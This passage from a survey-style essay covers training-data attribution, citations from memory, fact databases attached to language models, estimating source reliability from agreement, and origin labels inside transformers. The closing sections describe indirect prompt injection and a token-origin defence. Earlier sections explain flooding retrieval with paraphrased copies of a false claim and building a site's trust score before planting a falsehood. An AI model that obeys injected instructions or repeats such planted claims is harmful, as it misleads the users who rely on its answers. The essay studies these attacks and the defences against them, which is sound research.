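| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
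| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that support the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the model's probability of stating it about two and a half times as much. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for those TrackStar chose. A passage that states a fact can therefore teach it less well than one that only mentions the right names.

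This is better evidence than influence scores alone because the researchers changed the model. But extra training at the end differs from removing a document from the start. Chang and colleagues point out that a model may learn a common fact early, after which the passages that taught it have little further effect. Their test could miss such passages. They also found that the influential passages were more likely to state the fact when models were larger or had trained for longer. The gap between the passages that influence an answer and those that state the fact may well be smaller in today's much larger models, though it had not closed at 8 billion parameters.

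The cause of an answer is harder to define when several training documents state the same fact. Suppose a model always gets a fact wrong if no training document states it, and each document that states it halves the chance of an error. With ten such documents, the model is right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one of them lowers this only to 99.8%, so no single document seems to matter, but removing all ten lowers it to zero. If the ten are reprints of one agency story, the sensible test is to remove every copy, which requires knowing which documents are copies. Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicates under one title before training. This makes such a story easier to cite as a single source, but the title no longer shows who reprinted it.

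### Citations that nobody checks

A common objection to citations is that they make an answer look trustworthy to people who never open them. The risk is greater when a model cites from memory. Software that limits a model to real titles prevents invented references, like the one ChatGPT gave the physician, but it also removes the easiest error to notice, a title that doesn't exist. In the main *Cite Pretrain* tests, about two thirds of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations were still wrong after active indexing, and some of these looked convincing. For a claim about how Boston was improving access to technology, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", a real document in the collection that doesn't support the claim.

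Software can do some of the checking. Suppose a third of a model's citations are right, and a program that compares each claim with the cited text passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Of the citations that pass, 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.067), or about 82%, are right. Nearly two thirds of the answers lose their citation, which readers can take as a warning about those answers. The system would need access to the documents to do this, so it could also show the relevant passage, as OLMoTrace does and as systems that store facts outside the model can.

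Such a check tests only whether the cited source supports the answer and, as Abbas and colleagues found, can't identify answers that a model gave from memory. The same problem could arise if developers save money, as Khalifa and colleagues suggest, by giving identifiers only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. A model trained this way could learn a claim from a hoax page but name only reputable titles when asked for its source. If Wikipedia happened to contain the same claim, the citation would pass the check, and the reader would never learn about the hoax page.

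At their present accuracy, these methods are more useful to someone auditing a model than to an ordinary reader. An auditor can examine ten candidate documents and discard nine, but a reader who sees one title will probably assume it is correct. Huang and colleagues leave measuring how citations from memory affect people's trust to future work. A good study would deliberately include some wrong citations and count how many readers rely on the answer anyway.

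## Storing facts outside the model with their sources

A system that keeps its facts in a database can store each fact's source with it, so nobody has to work out the source from the model's weights later. The idea is older than language models. Cycorp had been building such a system, Cyc, for about four decades when Lenat and Marcus described it in 2023. Designers of newer systems train a language model to fetch facts from a database, or confine the effects of different training data to different parts of a network. They have made sources much easier to trace, but have done little to make a system's beliefs depend on how reliable its sources are.

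### One inference in Cyc

Cyc's knowledge base contains tens of millions of assertions, nearly all of them rules of thumb such as "people love their children". Cycorp's staff wrote them by hand in a formal logical language. A program called an inference engine answers questions by deriving new statements from the stored ones.

Each assertion in Cyc holds within a context. Cyc can include several Jedi in its Star Wars context and none in its real-world context without contradiction. A context can also contain what a person or group believes, so Cyc can store a claim without treating it as true. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts.

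Lenat and Marcus give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step, and ask whether the person is smiling.

| Step | Conclusion | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person loves the girl | She is the person's daughter; daughters are children; people love their children |
| 2 | The person knows she has walked | The person saw it; people who see an event know who did what |
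| 3 | She has achieved something significant | It was her first step; a first step is a significant achievement |
| 4 | The person is happy | Steps 1 to 3; a loved one's achievement makes people happy |
| 5 | The person is smiling | Step 4; happy people smile |

Cyc keeps the whole chain, including the provenance of every fact and rule in it. Suppose the description of the scene came from a neighbour, who later admits that the girl had been walking for weeks. Steps 3 to 5 lose their support, but steps 1 and 2 are unaffected. If a language model had only answered "yes", there would be no such way to trace what the neighbour's mistake affects.

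Because the rules have exceptions, the result is an argument rather than a proof. If each of the five rules other than "daughters are children" independently held 95% of the time, all five would hold only 77% of the time. When arguments conflict, Cyc uses further rules to choose between them, such as preferring the more specific argument.

Several of the 16 abilities that Lenat and Marcus want in a trustworthy AI concern sources. The first, explanation, includes giving a source for every piece of evidence. The eleventh is contexts, and the twelfth, meta-knowledge, covers the history of each fact and when to trust a particular source. They also want a system to revise old answers when new information arrives, and to weigh arguments for and against a conclusion, noting that people often prefer an expert's argument to a novice's. They describe in detail how Cyc handles provenance, but not how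 it would estimate whether one source is right more often than another.

### Joining Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus propose five ways to combine the two kinds of system. Cyc could:

- check a language model's statements and reject false ones;
- generate true statements for training, or filter false ones out of the training text;
- take in new assertions that a language model has translated from English;
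- derive further consequences from a conversation for the language model to put into words;
- supply an explanation, with sources, for a language model's conclusion.

The last proposal could produce a sound argument that the model didn't use to reach its answer, much as a correct citation can be unfaithful. Such an argument can still be useful evidence. In a medical project, Cyc looked for chains of causes that might explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. The chains implied other symptoms, which researchers could look for in the patient records.

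Using a language model to translate text into logic would address Cyc's largest labor requirement, the 2,000 person-years spent building its knowledge base. In an early trial, GPT-3 produced logic that looked plausible but had serious errors. When asked to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, it wrote a formula that represented the date as what touched the object. Later projects use newer language models to extract facts and store them in much simpler forms than Cyc's logic.

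### Training a model to look facts up

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) train models to fetch specific facts instead of memorising them. They later renamed these "limited memory" language models. Each fact is a triple of an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769).

GPT-4o first marked the facts in a small set of documents. The researchers used these examples to train a smaller model, which marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. This produced a database of 54.6 million triples and a training text with lookups written into it:

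Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The date appears twice. During training, the program ignores errors in predicting the first copy, which the database will supply:

loss = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens), summed over all tokens except fetched values and the marker that closes each lookup.

The second copy still counts, but the model can predict it by copying the first. Training therefore rewards the model for writing the right lookup and using the result, and does little to make it memorize the date. When the trained model writes a lookup, software finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value. If nothing is close enough, the software inserts "unknown".

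An editor can correct a fact by changing its entry, or remove it by deleting the entry. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on a benchmark about 200 invented authors. After they deleted the entries for 5% of the data, the model's answers about the deleted material were statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that had never learned it, and its other abilities didn't suffer. Real data would be harder to clean. The Wikipedia database has 8.5 million different relation names for 9.5 million entities, so the same fact may well appear under several names, and an editor would have to find them all.

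The next table compares models on the share of facts in their generated biographies that a trusted source supports, and on the share of factual statements they complete correctly.

| Model | Biographies | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Limited-memory, same size | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Limited-memory, database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 60.5% |

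The small model with a database nearly matched one 18 times its size. But without the database it still completed 38.5% of the statements, so some facts remain in its weights or are easy to guess. Provenance is also incomplete, because the three parts of a triple don't include a source.

### Entries that point to a document

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the successor to this system, replaces triples with short phrases copied from the training text and links each one to the document it came from, adding the source its predecessor lacked. When the model needs a fact, software uses the model's internal activity at that point to search for the closest entry, so the model no longer writes out a query.

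A 360-million-parameter model trained this way on Wikipedia answered 21.2% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. A version trained on more web text scored 21.7%, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the benchmark is meant to test how well models answer without looking anything up, and that version scored 0.5% with its database switched off.

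These citations are more likely to be faithful than those of a model citing from memory. In a sample of 100 questions about obscure subjects, the model gave 45 wrong answers, and in only one of these did it fetch the right fact but fail to use it. In 32 cases it fetched the wrong entry. For example, when asked who wrote *Rage*, it found Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the question was about Jonathan Kellerman's book. A reader who saw the source document could spot this kind of mistake at once.

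The software, not the text, also supplies the link to the document, so an author can't change it by claiming to be somebody else. An author can still put a false statement into the database by publishing it in a document that the developers collect.

Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, instead start with an existing database. They fine-tune already trained Qwen models to query it while writing and to mark every phrase that comes from it. In 10% of the training lookups, the database returns a failure marker, so the model learns to fall back on its weights. The marks distinguish database facts from those generated from the model's weights, a distinction that ordinary chatbots don't make. In the test passages, 22% of the tokens came from the database when it was an encyclopedic knowledge base, and 13% when it was a biomedical one.

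### Keeping datasets apart inside the weights

Other researchers leave knowledge in the weights but control which weights each source can affect. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) was designed to let organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. It uses a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token through a few of several parallel modules, called "experts".

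Each contributor copies part of a public model with 7 billion parameters and trains the copy on their own data, alongside the frozen original. Because each trained copy, or module, learns to work with the same original, the modules also work with one another when combined. No contributor sees another's data, and removing a module removes everything the combined model learned from that contributor.

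Adding seven modules for areas such as news, mathematics and Reddit posts raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news and barely affected unrelated tasks. But separation lowered performance, as a smaller version with four modules scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the same data together, with about twice the computation, scored 51.5.

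Removing a module and asking the question again shows, without retraining, whether the answer depended on that module's dataset. But the test can't identify a source within the dataset. The Reddit module was trained on posts by both pharmacologists and cranks, and nothing in it separates them.

Two of FlexOlmo's successors weaken this kind of provenance. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the method to the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Freezing the shared layers hurt performance at this stage, so they let each contributor's training change those layers and then averaged the results. Some of a contributor's influence can therefore remain in the shared layers after its module is removed. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) argue that fixed domains restrict what a model can learn. They make all the tokens in a document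 share a pool of experts and let groups of experts form during training. These groups specialise in subjects such as mathematics, but no longer correspond to any named dataset.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) treats about 6 million Wikipedia articles as separate sources. Each layer of the model has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 from which each article is assigned 100. A random number generator selects the 100 based on the article's title. Two articles share only one or two of these neurons on average, so an article's details are mostly stored in neurons where few other articles interfere. A separate module for each article would make the model impossibly large and prevent it from learning across articles.

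When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's neurons and used those of the most similar article instead, the model lost the facts found only in the first article but kept those that other articles also contained. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the first article. The researchers suggest using such comparisons to trace answers to their sources, but leave testing this to future work.

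Keeping a fact that other articles support makes sense for deletion but is a problem for provenance. The always-active neurons learn whatever many documents repeat, so the facts with the most support end up with no separate record of their sources. An earlier version of the method, in *Memorization Sinks* (2025), at least needed metadata that grouped duplicated examples, which a system would also need in order to discount copies.

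### What to store and what to learn

A searchable database can replace a lot of training for answering factual questions. In *Search From the Start* (2026), a 400-million-parameter model trained to search from the beginning of pretraining outscored a 3-billion-parameter model that couldn't search, despite using about 6,700 times less pretraining computation. But the amount of training a database can replace isn't fixed. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) compares models from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, varying the amounts of training text and searchable text. Search raised the probability given to the right answer more in smaller, less trained models, but raised accuracy more in larger, better trained ones.

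The form of the stored facts matters too. Feldman and colleagues also gave an ordinary model whole passages from Wikipedia. It completed 86.4% of factual statements, compared with 54.5% for their own model, but scored lower on questions about obscure subjects (33.9% against 50.6%). Passages preserve context that a short phrase loses. If an article reports that a bridge opened in 1923 "according to a discredited guidebook", an entry containing only "1923" omits the reason to doubt the date.

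Extraction also introduces errors. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check 790 of their automatic annotations, and it judged 76% fully correct. Cycorp's staff checked each assertion by hand, but nobody could do that for the 2.2 billion entries in the largest *Co-LMLM* database.

Some knowledge is hard to store in any of these forms. Lenat and Marcus doubt that even English can fully express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. A model also needs skills to use a database, such as detecting that it lacks a fact and identifying which *Rage* the user means. These skills have to stay in the weights, where their sources are still just as hard to trace.

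### Where a reliability score could go

When an entry points to a document, software could look up the document's publisher and the kind of claim, and use them to give the entry a reliability score. None of the newer systems does this. Limited-memory models take the closest match, and KARLA picks at random when several answers fit. A random pick is harmless for choosing which of Elvis Presley's awards to mention, but it could produce a wrong date when two entries disagree about when an event happened. FlexOlmo's router chooses modules by their relevance to the text. A developer could make it choose a doubtful module less often, but this would suppress everything the module had learned, including what was true.

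With individual entries, the calculation is simple. Suppose an archive that is right 90% of the time dates a bridge to 1932, and two travel sites that are each right 60% of the time date it to 1923. If these are the only possible years, equally likely beforehand, and the sources are independent, the odds in favour of 1932 are

9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1,

or 80%, although most of the entries give 1923. If one travel site copied the other, it drops out of the calculation, and the odds rise to 6 to 1. If the archive turns out to be right only 60% of the time, the probability of 1932 falls to 40% (with the travel sites independent again), and the system's answer changes without any retraining.

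To do this, a system would have to fetch every relevant entry, not just the closest one, and identify which entries share an origin. It would also need reliability scores, which software can try to estimate from how often sources agree.

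## Estimating source reliability from agreement between sources

People can rate the reliability of a few hundred news outlets by hand, but not of millions of websites. The alternative is to compare the sources' claims with one another. A claim is probably true if reliable sources make it, and a source is probably reliable if its claims are true. This reasoning is circular, but software can work through it in steps. Researchers call this approach truth discovery and developed most of it before language models became common.

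### Knowledge-Based Trust

At Google, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied the idea to the whole web. Search engines had mostly judged a site from outside, by signals such as how many other pages linked to it. Google's PageRank works this way, and it measures popularity more than accuracy. Dong and colleagues instead scored a site by the probability that a fact it states is correct:

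1. Assume that every source is right 80% of the time.
2. For each question, such as Barack Obama's nationality, calculate the probability of each answer from the accuracy of the sources that give it.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The facts came from 16 programs that extract triples from web pages and make far more mistakes than the pages do. A site's reliability estimate shouldn't fall because a program misread it, so Dong and colleagues added a second unknown to the model, whether the page really states the fact. In one illustration, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Together, five extraction programs report each country 12 times, so a simple count is a tie. Three of the programs mostly agree with one another, so the model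 gives their reports more weight and treats most of the stray reports of "Kenya" as misreadings. After estimating what the pages state, it gives "USA" a probability of 99.5%.

The team ran the method on 2.8 billion triples and had enough data to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They picked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and checked ten facts from each by hand. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, as when a site about Hindi films mainly states that each film is in Hindi, and none failed for stating falsehoods. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust. The hand check covered only high scorers, so it can't show how many accurate sites the method underrated.

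### When two weak sources outvote a strong one

Step 2 needs a rule for combining sources. Suppose a question has one right answer and *n* possible wrong ones, all equally tempting. A source with accuracy *A* gives the right answer with probability *A* and any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. Its vote for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

vote = ln(*nA* / (1 − *A*))

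When only one wrong answer is possible, this is the same as the rule for yes-or-no claims, and votes for the same answer again add up. In the bridge example, the vote of the archive (right 90% of the time) outweighed the combined votes of the two independent travel sites (60% each) when only two dates were possible. With more possible dates, the travel sites' combined votes can outweigh the archive's.

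| Possible wrong answers | Archive's vote | Travel sites' votes, added | Probability that the archive is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.81 | 80% |
| 4 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 48% |
| 10 | 4.50 | 5.42 | 28% |

If only one wrong answer is possible, the travel sites are both wrong 16% of the time and both right 36% of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence. If ten are possible, they give the same wrong answer only 1.6% of the time, so their agreement is much stronger evidence, as with the matching birthdays. The formula accounts for this by adding ln *n* to each vote, so the travel sites, with two votes, gain twice as much as the archive, with one.

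The assumption that all mistakes are equally likely matters a lot here. If the archive gives 1932 and the travel sites give 1923, the sites may have swapped two digits, which separate people could easily do. For such a likely error, the case with one wrong answer is the better guide, and the archive's date should outrank the sites'. Dong and colleagues tried a version that learned how common each answer was, but it did worse once they combined it with their model of extraction errors.

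### Weighted voting in retrieval

Retrieval systems usually choose documents by how well they match the question, so they can select an unreliable page that matches closely. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) combines retrieval with truth discovery in a system called RA-RAG. The system keeps each source's documents separate, and a language model answers the question once per source, reading only that source's three best matches. If the documents don't support the answer, software replaces it with "I don't know". Without this step, the system could credit a source with answers that came from the model's weights. The software also groups answers that mean the same thing.

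To estimate reliability, the system asks every source 200 questions without being given the right answers. All sources start with equal weight. The system takes a weighted vote on each question, then sets each source's reliability *w* to the share of its answers, excluding "I don't know", that match the winning answers. It changes the source's weight to *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources, and repeats the process.

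This weight is cruder than the logarithmic vote because it depends on how many sources are in the system. With only the archive and the two travel sites, the archive wins by 1.7 to 1.6. If a developer adds a fourth source that contains no information about bridges, the travel sites win by 2.8 to 2.6.

For a new question, RA-RAG queries sources from most to least reliable until four have given a relevant answer, then takes a vote among those four answers. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text processed per question from about 627,000 tokens to 5,400 and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Always using the four most reliable sources, even when they had nothing relevant, gave 68.9% accuracy.

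Hwang and colleagues tested the system on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They built the sources themselves so they would know how reliable each one was. A language model paraphrased documents with the right answer and wrote others that supported nine different wrong answers to each question. In the hardest test, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

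| Usually wrong sources, out of nine | Plain voting | RA-RAG | Voting with the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Weighting sources by reliability made no difference when nearly all the sources were good, but it helped a lot when most were bad. With seven bad sources, it raised accuracy from 47.7% to 72.2% on TriviaQA and from 38.2% to 55.7% on HotpotQA. The estimated reliabilities worked almost as well as the true ones.

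Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 for the share of claims that human fact-checkers had found true. This is a fairly easy test, since the news probably covered many of the claims and may have reported the fact-checks too. The researchers expect the method to work less well on specialised topics, where there is little to check a claim against. The estimates also stay fixed between updates, so a reliable account that was hacked would keep its weight until the next one.

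### When the majority is wrong

RA-RAG could find the two good sources among nine because the bad ones chose their wrong answers at random from nine possibilities. When two good sources both answered a question, they agreed about 81% of the time, while two bad ones agreed about 10% of the time. If the seven bad sources had all given the same wrong answer whenever they were wrong, any two of them would have agreed about 82% of the time, and the vote would have rated them as the reliable ones. Hwang and colleagues didn't test this case.

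The limitation goes deeper than one system, and a little algebra on yes-or-no questions shows why. Give each source a score *e* = 2*A* − 1, which is 0 for a source that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. If two independent sources agree on a fraction *g* of the questions, then

*e*₁ × *e*₂ = 2*g* − 1.

The archive would agree with each travel site on 58% of such questions, and the travel sites would agree with each other on 52%. The products are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and the archive's *e*² is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 0.64. Software can calculate this without being given any right answers. But *e* could be either 0.8 or −0.8, because reversing the sign of every source's *e* would leave the agreement rates unchanged. The archive could therefore be right 90% of the time or 10% of the time.

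*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) applies the same approach to a group of language models that answer the same questions, and its proof also recovers each model's reliability from agreement among pairs and triples. Agreement alone can't establish which side is right, so most methods assume that sources are usually better than chance. Dong and colleagues also tried starting from facts already in Freebase, a public database, instead of assuming that every source was 80% accurate. This reduced the average squared error of their probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054, but many of the answers they used for scoring also came from Freebase, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

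A later method can reject one kind of bad majority. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, wanted website owners to gain nothing by misleading an AI search engine. Their system drafts a summary from the other sources, splits it into single claims, and checks whether the source under review supports or contradicts each one. The source's score is

agreement with other sources on the same claim − agreement on different claims.

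The second term subtracts agreement that would occur regardless of the facts. A source that affirms every claim agrees with its peers just as often on mismatched claims as on matched ones, so it scores zero. If two independent sources are each right 90% of the time and half the claims are true, they agree on 82% of matched claims and 50% of mismatched ones, which gives a score of 0.32. The system drops sources that score below a threshold and rewrites the summary from the remaining ones.

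On Natural Questions, the final summaries gave the right answer 72.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for summaries that kept only claims with majority support and 25.1% for ordinary summaries. When the researchers added four sources that contradicted every claim, simple majority scoring scored them favorably, while their scores under the new method stayed near zero.

But those four sources were uninformative, which is easier to detect than a coordinated lie. Several sites that told the same detailed false story would support and reject the same claims, so their agreement would give them all high scores. Jiang and colleagues prove their guarantees only for sources that err independently. In the main tests, the four fully reliable documents were all paraphrases of one reference answer, so even the good sources agreed partly because they had a common origin.

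### Copies and floods

Copying does more damage here than when the system knows each source's reliability, because it also distorts the reliability estimates. Suppose one travel site copies everything from the other. They now agree on all the yes-or-no questions, and each still agrees with the archive on 58%. The same algebra gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for each travel site and 58% for the archive.

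*CrEst* (2025) has a similar weakness. It represents each document as a point in a space where similar texts are close together, and uses only the distances between documents to estimate how far each one is from an unseen true document. With three documents, the estimated error of document 1 is (*D*₁₂ + *D*₁₃ − *D*₂₃)/2, where *D* is the squared distance between two documents. If documents 2 and 3 are identical, the formula gives both an error of zero.

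Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, use shared mistakes to detect copying, reasoning that independent sources will often agree on the truth but rarely make the same error. Suppose two sources are each right 60% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. In their model, each shared mistake then multiplies the odds of copying by about 20, while each shared right answer multiplies them by only about 1.5 and each disagreement divides them by five. The method counts only the part of a source's vote that it probably reached independently, and updates the estimates of copying, accuracy and truth in turn.

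One test compared ways of combining author lists from 877 online bookstores, using the covers of 100 books as the correct answers. Plain voting was right for 71% of the books. Weighting votes by each store's accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying between stores raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. The bookstores that others copied most were not especially accurate, and a vote among only those stores was right for 58% of the books.

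Copying from a good source is harder to detect because, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out, such copiers share few mistakes. Reprints of a news agency that is nearly always right would escape detection, and they would all appear to confirm its rare errors. The survey also lists patterns that are harder to detect, such as copying through an intermediary. Comparing every pair of sites also takes a lot of computation. The 5.6 million websites in the Google study make almost 16 trillion pairs, and Dong and colleagues left copy detection at that scale as an open problem.

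Someone who wants to spread a false claim can create copies of it. Language models are easy to mislead this way if they receive the documents unweighted. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models prefer several paraphrases of one piece of evidence to independent evidence, so an attacker needs only to fill the context with rewordings of a claim. It recommends removing duplicates and deliberately retrieving documents that disagree.

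RA-RAG's way of choosing sources gives some protection, because a thousand new sites with poor scores are left out of the vote if four better sources have answered the question. But if no established source covers the claim, the system goes down its list until it reaches the new sites. A patient attacker could also fill the sites with true facts from an encyclopedia first, then add the false claim once their scores were high. If enough of these sites repeat the claim, the system will count it as true, and it will no longer look like a shared mistake. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava saw the same danger with ordinary duplicates and insisted on looking for copying from the first round, before the copies could win a vote.

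Newer work deals with the notes that AI agents store and later retrieve. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) argues that existing methods either treat evidence as independent or fix the links between sources in advance, although two notes may depend on each other for one question and not for another. It argues that these methods therefore leave false majorities unresolved.

### Sources that are good on some subjects

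Suppose a football club's website is right about 95% of 80 kick-off times and 40% of 20 statements about its manager's future, for an overall accuracy of 84%. If we weight each source's vote by the natural log of its odds of being right, the overall accuracy gives the website a weight of 1.66 on a yes-or-no question about the manager. Its accuracy on that subject gives a weight of −0.41, so a claim the website makes about the manager should count slightly against that claim being true.

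The obvious remedy is to treat the site as two sources. Dong and colleagues could define a source as narrowly as one kind of fact on one page, such as the birth dates on a single page. But small sources provide little evidence. Even the 20 statements about the manager leave a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points, and 74% of the pages in Dong and colleagues' data yielded fewer than five triples. Their software therefore merged sources with too few facts, combining, for example, a site's birth dates with its birthplaces.

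*Distilling Information Reliability and Source Trustworthiness from Digital Traces* (Tabibian, Valera and colleagues, 2016) estimates how trustworthy each source is on each topic from people's reactions instead of agreement between sources. They measured how long a statement on Wikipedia lasted before an editor removed it, and how soon users approved an answer on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Their model also estimates how unsettled each Wikipedia article is, so a source doesn't lose trust just because editors are fighting over the subject. The Wikipedia data covered about 19 million additions and removals in 100,000 articles. But editors remove text for many reasons besides error, and most of the web has no editors whose removals could be tracked.

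### Scores, prompts and written descriptions

Some recent retrieval systems judge reliability using information other than agreement between sources. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which deals with health questions, multiplies each document's relevance by a fixed number for its type, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Because the number depends only on type, copying a document doesn't raise it, and a careful blog gets the same number as a careless one. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) adjusts each source's score after users give feedback on answers, which helps only where users can recognise a wrong answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses signals such as search rank to choose documents and proves, under certain assumptions, limits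 on the harm that malicious documents can do.

The simplest approach is to ask the language model which documents to trust. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this as an addition to its method for detecting disagreement. The method splits an answer into claims and labels whether each retrieved document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. The model then receives the conflicts between documents and answers again. On TruthfulQA, this raised the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-20b from 82.60% to 85.03%. Also asking the model to assess the documents' trustworthiness before it answered again raised accuracy to 85.19%, a further gain of one right answer in about 600 questions.

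That is close to nothing, which fits the Learn2Discern finding that models made weak use of reliability. ConflictScore treats all documents equally, which can make answers worse. When asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, one model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. It switched to the wrong answer after noting that several authoritative-looking documents said chewing was illegal too.

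A written description can carry more information than a score. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) provides 21,921 web documents about 200 news outlets so that models can write "media background checks", which cover who owns an outlet, how it makes money, its political leaning and any fact-checks it has failed. A background check can record that a site is dependable on local politics but poor on vaccines, and a reader can look up the evidence. To use the description in a weighted vote, a model would still have to convert it into a numerical degree of trust.

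The models also leave out most of the facts in checks written by volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, reproduced 29.9% of these facts and got 9.0% wrong. Without the collected documents, it reproduced 28.3%. GPT-5-mini made fewer errors (5.5%) but reproduced slightly fewer facts. The models' checks were worst for local news outlets. In a separate review by two of the researchers, 71% of these local checks scored at most 1 out of 3 for how much they would help a reader judge the outlet. The only finding in one check was that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun* failing a fact-check, which could mean that the paper is accurate or that nobody has checked. Agreement between sources is also little help in judging such papers, because much of what they report appears nowhere else.

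## Marking the origin of every token inside the transformer

A retrieval system may store the source website of each passage and a good estimate of that site's reliability, but it can lose both when it joins the passages into one text for the model. Several teams have therefore changed the model itself so that every token comes with an origin label that the application supplies and the text can't alter.

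Labeling tokens by origin is a defense against indirect prompt injection, in which fetched text, such as an email, contains an instruction that the model follows even though neither the user nor the operator gave it. The labels record who may give instructions, not how reliable a source is, so an encyclopedia and a hoax site get the same label. Labeling is still the most direct attempt so far to carry source information through a model's computation.

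### Why attention has no term for the source

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer updates that vector with information from earlier tokens. This step is called attention. The token being updated produces a query vector *q*, and each token it can read produces a key *k* and a value *v*. The model scores each of these tokens by

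score = *q* · *k* / √*d*,

where *d* is the length of the query and key lists. It turns the scores into weights by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total, then adds up the values in those proportions. Queries and keys both come from the tokens' vectors, so nothing in the formula stands for who supplied the text. The word "send" starts with the same vector whether a user typed it or a web page contained it.

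Developers give chatbots some information about origin by putting special marker tokens around the operator's instructions, the user's messages and search results. But a marker is just another token, and the model has to learn to apply it to the hundreds of words that follow. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) probed models' internal activity and found that models assign text to a role more by how it sounds than by its markers.

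### One token in a Provenance-Aware Transformer

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) proposes the Provenance-Aware Transformer, in which the application gives every token one of four labels, called rings.

| Ring | Origin | Intended role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator, who runs the application | Sets the rules |
| 1 | The assistant's own earlier words | Material to build on |
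| 2 | The user, and other content the application permits | The task and its context |
| 3 | External text, such as web pages and emails | No authority |

The application doesn't have to read the text to assign a ring, since it knows which channel the text came through.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and a fetched web page contains the token "1923". The application labels the token Ring 3. The model looks up the token's usual vector and adds a second one, the origin embedding, which all Ring 3 tokens share:

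*x* = token vector + α × origin vector

The scale α starts at 0.1, and training adjusts it. The next operation in the network, normalisation, rescales the sum of the token vector and the scaled origin vector to a standard size. If the token vectors grow during training and the origin vector doesn't, the origin's share of the sum shrinks, but a larger α can restore it.

The third component acts inside attention:

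score = *q* · *k* / √*d* + *B*(ring of the reading token, ring of the token it reads)

*B* is a table of 16 learned numbers that every layer uses. Before the training against unwanted instructions, 14 of them are zero and the other two are large negative numbers, which apply when the assistant's or the user's tokens attend to external text. Without the entry for the user's tokens, the assistant could pick up external content indirectly through them. The operator's text needs no such entry as long as it comes first, because tokens can't attend to what comes after them.

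Such a penalty might be −5. Suppose the assistant, about to write its answer, scores "1923" at 2 and the user's word "bridge" at 1, and no other token matters. Without the penalty, "1923" gets *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹), or 73% of the attention. With it, the score falls to −3 and the share to 1.8%. Rewriting the web page can change *q* · *k*, but not the ring or the penalty.

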